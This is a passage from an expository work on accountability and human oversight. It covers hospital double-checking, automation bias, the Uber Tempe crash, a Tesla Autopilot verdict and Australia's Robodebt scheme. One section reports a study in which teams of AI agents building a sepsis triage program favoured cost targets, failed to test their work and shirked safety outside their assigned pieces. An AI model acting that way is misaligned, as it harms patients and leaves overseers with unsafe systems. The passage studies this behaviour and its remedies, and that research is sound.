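The constants are expert judgements, not measurements, and an analyst has to decide which row fits each pair of checkers. The table is still useful for showing how quickly the benefit of a second checker disappears as dependence increases. Under high dependence, the second checker catches at most half of what the first missed, however good she is on her own.

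Many hospitals require two nurses to check a child's medicine, so shared checks have been tested there at scale. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses in a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. For most medicines the hospital required an independent check, in which neither nurse tells the other what to expect. Of the 3,563 doses that needed an independent check, only 36 got one, while 3,296 got a "primed" check, in which one nurse first told the other some of the details, such as the drug's name.

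The primed checks made no detectable difference. Nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without a complete one. Only 231 doses lacked a complete check, however, so the comparison does not rule out a moderate benefit. The 36 independent checks were far too few to judge their effect. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

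Optional checks looked more effective. When nurses could choose, they asked for a second check on about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error on those doses were 29% lower. Nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask. Nurses may have asked when they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful. But Westbrook and colleagues did not assign the checks at random, so other differences could explain the result.

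*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a trial published in March 2026, had 82 nurses work in pairs through simulated rounds containing planted errors. They checked alone in some rounds and double-checked independently in others. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%. If two nurses each caught 66.3% and missed errors independently, together they would catch about 89%. Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence predicts 77.5%, almost exactly the observed rate, even though the nurses were supposed to be working separately.

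The close match may be partly luck, since the formula doesn't distinguish two people overlooking the same thing from two people trying less hard. The trial found signs of reduced effort, which psychologists call social loafing. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first checker of a pair. Double-checking brought no significant improvement for them, whereas experienced nurses caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% with a partner.

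Other hospital evidence is mixed. In an earlier randomised simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018), 7 of 21 pairs told to double-check found the planted errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs told to check singly. In some pairs, the second nurse wrongly reassured a colleague who had voiced a concern. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of thirteen studies, found too little evidence to say that two checkers are better than one. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* reports that after a hospital stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines, neither errors nor deaths in hospital increased over 40 months and 4,417 children.

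*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out that two nurses' signatures in a hospital record don't show which kind of check took place. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses don't follow the procedure. In the benefit office, the supervisor's check is primed by design, because her Friday list shows only the caseworker's decisions.

Two people can also depend on the same machine. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simplified flight simulator. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and half of the students had a computer aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for six others. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while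 those without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though they knew the gauges were always right.

The students with the aid nevertheless did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 without it. They already thought the aid was less reliable than it was, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Telling reviewers that a model makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough.

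In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka et al. (2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation missed and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. Training people about automation bias reduced the wrongly followed instructions but not the missed events, perhaps because trained people can question a wrong instruction but have nothing to prompt them when the automation misses an event.

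### Answering for the result or for the method

Reviewers may pay more attention if they expect someone to question them. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students in a simulated flight task. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation errors than students who did not expect to answer for anything.

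The effect of accountability didn't carry over neatly to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran simulated flights with pilots used to computerised cockpits and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Possibly the pilots already felt as accountable as an experimenter could make them. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* found that both students and commercial pilots who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But those feelings were not randomly assigned. Careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable, in which case making careless pilots formally accountable would change little.

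It also matters whether people answer for the result of a decision (outcome accountability) or for how they reached it (process accountability). The caseworker would face outcome accountability if his appraisal depended on how many of his refusals an appeal panel overturned. He would face process accountability if someone picked a few of his files each week and asked him to show which documents he had read and explain why he agreed with the model.

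In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the psychological research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. People are most likely to do so when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in the process than in a particular outcome. People who know what the audience wants tend to shift their views towards it, and those who learn only after making a decision that they must explain it tend to look for ways to defend it.

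The caseworker's supervisor asks him only about speed and does not meet most of these conditions, so making him more accountable to her would probably just make him faster.

Psychologists favoured process accountability, plausibly enough, because good decisions sometimes turn out badly and people who expect punishment for bad luck may become anxious and defensive. Later tests suggest that its benefit depends on the task. In *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) had people learn to predict results from several cues. Process accountability led to better judgments when each cue simply added to or subtracted from the answer. It had no such advantage when the meaning of one cue depended on another, because it encouraged people to analyse the cues one by one, which works poorly on such problems. Spotting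 that two payslips came from the same employer is a problem of this harder kind, since neither payslip is suspicious alone.

In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their process, their results, both or neither. Forecasters who answered for results were more accurate than those who answered for process, and the difference grew over time. Those who answered for process shared more useful knowledge with others. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for process, and shared knowledge better than those who answered only for results.

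Outcome accountability suited the tournament because every question eventually had a known answer against which forecasters were scored. Most approval queues don't work this way. A claimant who gives up after a wrong refusal never appears in the appeal figures, so scoring the caseworker on overturned refusals would reward him for refusing people who don't appeal. Process accountability avoids that problem but encourages empty paperwork, since a reviewer can record a check she never made. An office could combine the two by giving someone a random sample of closed claims and twenty minutes to work out the right answer to each without seeing the original decision. That person would then ask the caseworker to explain any difference. The sample would include people who never complained, and the caseworker couldn't know in advance which files he would have to defend.

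### Teams of AI agents

Organisations now also divide work among several AI agents, models that use tools such as a file system or a chat channel to carry out tasks. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared such teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams were better at reaching business goals but worse at respecting ethical and safety goals. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then investigated why, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

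In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to reach 95%, and treating 27 while discharging the rest would cost about $1,445 per patient. The task went either to a single agent or to a team in which a manager agent split the work into eight pieces and gave each to a different coder agent.

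With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents' average advantage fell from 24 points to 4 when Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these behaviours.

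Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not work. Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file in the project, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points on average. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a document that the manager agent wrote at the start, setting out what a safe system had to do. This combination raised the share by 32 points.

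Naming a lead helped less when the agents had to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation. A lead alone brought no significant improvement, while the combination recovered about two thirds of a smaller gap. Differences in testing and fixing explained little of the gap on that task. On the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues did not control which teams tested their programs, so the link between testing and safety could partly reflect something else. The safety score also counts only missed cases, so a program that treated every patient would get a perfect score at four times the permitted cost.

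Some of these results closely resemble the human evidence. Peer review helped the agents as little as a primed check helped the nurses in Sydney. Naming someone also works on people, at least in simple situations. In a 1975 field experiment by the psychologist Thomas Moriarty, a sunbather left a radio on a beach towel and an accomplice took it. Of the 20 bystanders the sunbather had asked to keep watch, 19 tried to stop the thief, compared with 4 of the 20 the sunbather had not asked.

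But the agent teams as a whole did far worse than a single agent, whereas a hypothetical group of five of Darley and Latané's students was about as likely to help by the end of the seizure as one student alone. The division of labour probably explains much of the difference. All the students had the same reason to leave the room, but each coder agent had its own piece of the program, and nobody had the job of checking whether the pieces worked together. The agents' failure is closer to that of an official who treats a problem as outside their job than to that of a bystander who hopes somebody else will call for help.

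The motives also differ. The volunteer's dilemma depends on reviewers who want to avoid the effort of checking, and the agents had no salaries, quotas or reputations to protect. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that developers train agents to follow instructions closely and not go beyond their assigned task. If so, threatening an agent with consequences probably wouldn't help, and it would be more useful to make safety part of some agent's task. The authority that came with the task may matter too. The safety lead could repair any part of the program, including other agents' code, while a caseworker with the same title but no way to change the benefit model could only report the payslip error in a memo that the committee might not read.

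## Operators blamed for automation they did not control

A company that puts someone in charge of an automated system usually expects her to step in when the system fails, and holds her responsible for the result if she doesn't. That is fair only if she could have stepped in. Decades before anyone tested a self-driving car on a public road, psychologists had reasons to doubt that operators could do so.

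### The tasks that automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mostly about industrial plants, starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to replace them with automation. The designer can automate only the tasks he knows how to specify, so the operator is left with the rest, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over if it goes wrong.

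People are bad at monitoring automation. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm helps, but someone has to notice when the alarm isn't working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

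Taking over is also hard because skills fade without use. An operator who once ran a plant by hand may be a beginner again after years of monitoring it, and she will need those skills when something unusual has happened, which is when the job is hardest. She will also lack a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but nobody can do this in an emergency. Operators get less practice as automation improves, so Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

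If an organisation bought a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for a task, it's unclear how a human reviewer could tell which of the computer's decisions to accept, and Bainbridge calls the reviewer's task impossible.

She suggests remedies such as letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift or giving them time on a simulator. But she thinks no operator can help if a failure develops within a few seconds. Such a system needs a reliable automatic response, and if designers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system. Uber later designed its test cars on almost the opposite principle.

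### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who gets the blame when automation fails and the operator did not control it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology. She thinks this can happen without anyone deliberately looking for a scapegoat.

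Her first example is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down as designed. But a relief valve jammed open, so cooling water drained out, and backup water couldn't get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

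The operators in the control room had misleading information. They had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout the accident. With alarms going off around them, they decided there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted.

The operators therefore made the accident much worse. But the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. The workers who tested the valves were following instructions that cut corners to save time and money. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on "human error". A later Associated Press story mentioned only at the end that control rooms were often badly designed. The presidential commission found systemic problems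 at the plant, but still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. As Elish observes, "human error" in such cases usually refers to the operators' errors, though humans also designed the control room.

In her other main example, the operators had enough information to save themselves but couldn't make sense of it. Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009 when ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the plane switched to a mode in which its computers no longer prevented a stall. One of the two junior pilots pulled back on his stick, probably in panic, and kept the nose up after the plane had stalled, when he should have lowered it.

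The plane's design made this mistake harder to notice. Neither pilot could feel the other's inputs through his own stick, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back without either knowing. When the angle of the wings became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose brought the reading back into range, so the correct response set off the warning again. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board. Both junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, where pilots monitor more than they fly.

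French investigators described a combination of causes, including the frozen tubes, the feedback from the plane's systems, and the crew's training and responses. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN reported only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so it can hand over a plane in a very confusing state without officially failing. That leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that could have failed.

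This point seems stronger than the one about headlines, since Elish chose her cases to illustrate the concept and they can't show how often operators take too much blame. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. Its display showed that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. The blame went to the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the fault, that the machine had clearly failed to do what its makers intended, and that investigators had months to look into the accidents before the public heard about them. She expects moral crumple zones mainly where an accident becomes famous immediately and the technology performed as designed.

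### The crash in Tempe

One example is the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, at a place with no crosswalk, when a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit her. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the software, and to take over in an emergency.

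In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
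| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It went back to "other", with Herzberg now partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognised an emergency, and held back from braking for one second |
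| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer away, at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was moving across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people crossed this way, because it trained its operators to watch for them.

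Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. When it ended, the software could brake hard only if that would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise, it would slow the car gradually, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe.

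The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies thought the radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one set of commands over the other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly. Uber's engineers solved the compatibility problems by December 2018, nine months after the crash.

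Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual on a laptop. It then moved the recording to a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this removed a safeguard, since the second person could also spot hazards and remind the driver of her duties. The remaining operator had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

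Vasquez looked away much more than the tablet required. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where, according to the NTSB, she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

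Her lawyers gave a different account of why she wasn't watching the road. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), they said she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

Uber could have found this out earlier, because a camera in the car filmed its operators. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, but they still caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and fired the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez, who had completed the route 73 times. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

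### Who faced what

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and monitor the software. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address automation complacency as contributing factors. Automation complacency is related to automation bias and occurs when people stop watching a system that rarely fails. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg, who had drugs in her blood, had crossed outside a crosswalk. But the NTSB doesn't assign legal fault, and US law bars people from using its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

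Prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber before, so they passed the charging decision to neighbouring Yavapai County. The county attorney there found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company in a short letter that gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She returned the case to Maricopa County to decide on other charges and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. After that, the criminal case concerned only the operator.

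Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that a crash was inevitable once Uber put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that her only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

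Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona, according to Fortune (2019). The governor had already suspended its permission to test there. Uber also had to give the NTSB its data and explain its decisions, and the NTSB published a detailed account of the company's failings. In Bovens's terms, the NTSB was a forum that could question and judge Uber, though it could only recommend changes. Prosecutors charged none of the managers who had approved the braking design or the move to a single operator.

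### How much of the blame was misplaced

Vasquez is a less clear example of a moral crumple zone than the operators at Three Mile Island. They acted on false readings, whereas she had a clear view of the road and knew how to brake. Uber would not have punished her for taking over. She started streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so the boredom of that trip can't explain why she did. Bainbridge's half-hour limit doesn't explain it either, because it applies to people who are trying to pay attention.

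Visual Expert, a website on human perception, defends Vasquez by arguing that the NTSB's conclusion contradicts its own analysis. The NTSB wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation and that long periods of distraction are a typical effect of complacency, yet it named one operator's distraction as the probable cause. The objection is partly convincing. The claim that an attentive operator could have stopped the car isn't very useful if few people can stay attentive in that job for months. Supervisors caught 18 operators using their phones despite rarely checking, which suggests that inattention was common.

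But a mistake can be both predictable and blameworthy. If many employees in a warehouse steal, the owner should probably lock the doors, but the employees are still to blame for stealing. Vasquez could have turned off the show, even though she could not have guaranteed perfect attention for a whole shift.

Under Thompson's causal test, a person is a cause of a harm if it would not have happened without their contribution. The test counts Vasquez as a cause of Herzberg's death, probably along with whoever decided to run the car without working emergency braking, and perhaps whoever removed the second operator. Blaming her doesn't reduce the blame they deserve. Under the controllability principle, similarly, Vasquez is responsible for where she looked, and Uber's managers are responsible for the design of the car and of her job.

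The main error in Tempe seems to have been blaming the managers too little, and I'm less sure that anyone blamed Vasquez too much. Her case was not strictly an accountability gap, because she could have prevented the harm and had to answer for it. But punishing her did very little to make the next test safer. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds. Uber could have taken at least some of these precautions before the crash.

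### A jury that divided the fault

The court in Vasquez's criminal case could not assign a percentage of the fault to Uber. A civil jury might have, but Uber settled with Herzberg's family before trial. Seven years after the Tempe crash, a Florida jury divided the fault for another death between a driver and Tesla.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026) gives these details.

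In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

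Tesla maintained, in a statement quoted by the legal blog Cases of Note (2025), that McGee alone was at fault because he was speeding and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. If Tesla's account is right, McGee had more control over his car's speed than Vasquez had over hers before she intervened. He was also a customer, whereas Uber was paying Vasquez to watch the road. Yet the jury assigned Tesla part of the fault, and no court assigned any to Uber. The type of legal case probably explains this difference better than how much control each driver had.

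Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that the plaintiffs hired a forensic data expert, who showed that Tesla had important crash data it had repeatedly denied having. The public might never have learned this if the case had settled early instead of going to trial.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In November 2026, the company was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side argues that Tesla misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

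A manufacturers' trade association also told the court that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving, according to *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the award or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Technology, 2026). Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

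The manufacturers' argument works only if the product did not contribute to the driver's recklessness. Bainbridge's paper suggests that a system that does most of the driving will make people less attentive, and a company that knows this can design for it. But the design isn't to blame for every careless driver. McGee might have reached for his phone in an ordinary car too, and the jury, which assigned him two thirds of the fault, seems to have allowed for that possibility.

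### Experiments on blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. One driver controlled the car and a second could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. But if a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The Tempe crash was of this kind, since the software failed to brake and Vasquez failed to take over.

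Participants might not have realised how hard it is to take over from a machine. Niek Beckers and colleagues examined this possibility in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022). Their participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most. Explaining Bainbridge's ironies to a jury may therefore not change how it divides the blame.

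However, in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for mistakes in the same situations. People seem to judge a machine more harshly when it drives alone than when there is also a human to blame. The three studies don't predict verdicts very well, because they used short descriptions of crashes, while the jury in Florida heard evidence about Tesla's own conduct.

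Awad and colleagues worried that leaving safety standards to juries would put too little pressure on the makers of faulty systems, and suggested national regulation instead. The Florida verdict weakens this worry somewhat, because even a third of the fault proved very expensive for the manufacturer. But if the experiments reflect how the public reacts, a company could reduce the blame it receives by adding a human supervisor, even one who makes the car hardly any safer.

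Elish recounts that Google's self-driving car programme decided it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control to a human in an emergency, and changed its focus to cars without a human supervisor. Such a car has nobody in the driver's seat to blame, but Elish suspects that other drivers can still be blamed in part. Google attributed nearly all of its early test crashes to the humans in other cars. Many were rear-end collisions, and Elish thinks Google's cars may have helped cause some of them by driving more cautiously than the people behind them expected.

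## Australia's Robodebt scheme: approvals spread across two departments

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The errors in the scheme, known as Robodebt, came from simple division. It used no machine learning, so nobody could claim, as in Matthias's responsibility gap, that a machine had learned something its makers couldn't foresee. Unlike the Vasquez case, where one operator could have braked at the last second, Robodebt involved many officials and ministers who could have stopped it, and some of them knew that government lawyers thought it unlawful.

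### How averaging invented debts

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, so recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. Robodebt spread each total evenly over the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a kitchen hand earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 on benefit. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefit. Averaging her income over the year gives

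(13 × A$2,000) / 26 = A$1,000

for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Now take a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$50, so the system would conclude that the government had overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight and demand A$5,850. Averaging also understates her earnings from the months when she had a job, but this doesn't help her, because she received no benefit then.

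The system often averaged income over whatever period of employment the employer had given, rather than the whole year. This finding comes from a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to testify, which reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its senior barrister, Greggery (2023), quotes the finding in *Justice for Robodebt*. Exact dates would have protected the kitchen hand, but not a casual worker whose shifts varied within a single job.

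Officials had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 the department that designed it compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

### The check that moved to the recipient

Officials had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence of steady income. Otherwise, someone had to find out what the recipient had earned each fortnight, which was slow. According to Information Age, the department could manage fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year, while the new scheme was supposed to carry out about 867,000 interventions in three years, nearly ten times as many per year.

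Robodebt reached that number by making recipients investigate the discrepancies themselves. Each recipient got a letter asking them to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the system averaged their income and the department claimed the debt. The department could then cut their current benefit, send debt collectors or take their tax refund. Some claims went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so a recipient who got a letter in 2016 could need payslips from a job they had left five years earlier.

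In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them. Some might not have received the letter because it went to an old address, and others might not have understood it, but under the scheme, failing to respond was grounds for a debt. Recipients had to disprove the calculation, even though they had the least information about it.

Putting staff back into the process didn't solve this. Staff had also averaged incomes when they ran the scheme by hand, before the online system started in July 2016. After a public outcry in early 2017, Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, required a manual step before any calculation based on averaging, but an official at that step could follow every instruction and still produce an unlawful debt. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw that the process missed information she needed. She told her supervisor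 and a help desk in 2016, and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns.

The government claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people under the scheme. It recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 of them, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026). One was Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse who had just finished maternity leave. In 2017 the government took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, even though she had agreed to a payment plan. She then could not afford medical care for her sick daughter. Families linked several suicides to the debts.

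In 2020 the government cancelled the averaged debts, promised refunds, and settled a class action with A$112 million in compensation. The claimants later challenged that settlement using evidence from the Royal Commission, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million, again from public funds.

### What the approvers knew in 2014 and 2015

Two departments shared responsibility for welfare. The Department of Social Services set policy and advised on the law. The Department of Human Services paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink. Each department had its own minister and a secretary, its most senior official. Human Services designed Robodebt, but Social Services had most of the expertise in welfare law, and its minister would have to take the proposal to Cabinet.

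The idea came from a compliance branch in Human Services that was under pressure to do more reviews. In June 2014 its staff wrote that legislation was no barrier. They had misread a section that allows averaging only in specific circumstances. Social Services asked its own lawyers, who advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. A former director there later called the advice "black and white", according to the broadcaster SBS. Social Services had little to lose by objecting then, and a firm written objection might have ended the plan. But the Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed the advice to Human Services at the time, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

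Objecting became harder after Scott Morrison took over as Social Services minister in December 2014. He asked for ways to tighten welfare payments and presented himself as a "welfare cop". Kathryn Campbell, the secretary of Human Services, had her deputy, Malisa Golightly, prepare a brief for him. In January 2015 Social Services finally sent Human Services its legal objection. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, responded with a draft that left out averaging and the need for new legislation. Social Services had the warning about legislation restored, but in milder words.

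Morrison therefore knew that lawyers wanted the law changed when he signed the brief on February 20, 2015, and told officials to develop the proposal. Changing the law would have been awkward for him because the government needed votes from outside its coalition to pass bills in the Senate, and many bills from the previous budget had still not passed. Delay would also have put about A$1 billion of promised savings at risk.

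Within a week, Human Services had drafted a Cabinet proposal with an assurance that no new legislation was needed. The final version did not explicitly mention averaging and included a statement that the way officials assessed income would not change, although the plan itself was the same. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) later concluded in its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) that Withnell had deliberately led two Social Services officials to believe that the scheme would not involve averaging.

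Several other people could still have stopped the proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had read an emphatic warning from a colleague in January. The Royal Commission accepted that she didn't know averaging would go ahead, but found that she avoided looking into it too closely because Human Services resisted the advice and the minister wanted the plan. The commission also found that Campbell knew the proposal was misleading and kept quiet, though Campbell called her failure to correct it an oversight. But it thought Marise Payne, then the minister for human services, was entitled to rely on the assurance.

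A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on March 25, 2015, as part of a submission with 51 proposals. By then the scheme had passed through two departments, two ministers' offices and the committee, but most of these approvers had read the same misleading text, so their approvals added little independent checking. Approving the proposal also had no adverse consequences for them at the time. The savings went into the next budget, and other people would receive the false debts later.

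Bad news then did not easily reach senior officials. After the pilot, staff drafted a brief for Campbell, but an email recorded that Withnell had decided not to send it. The Royal Commission thought that either Campbell had heard the results orally and preferred not to have them in writing, or people were afraid to tell her.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

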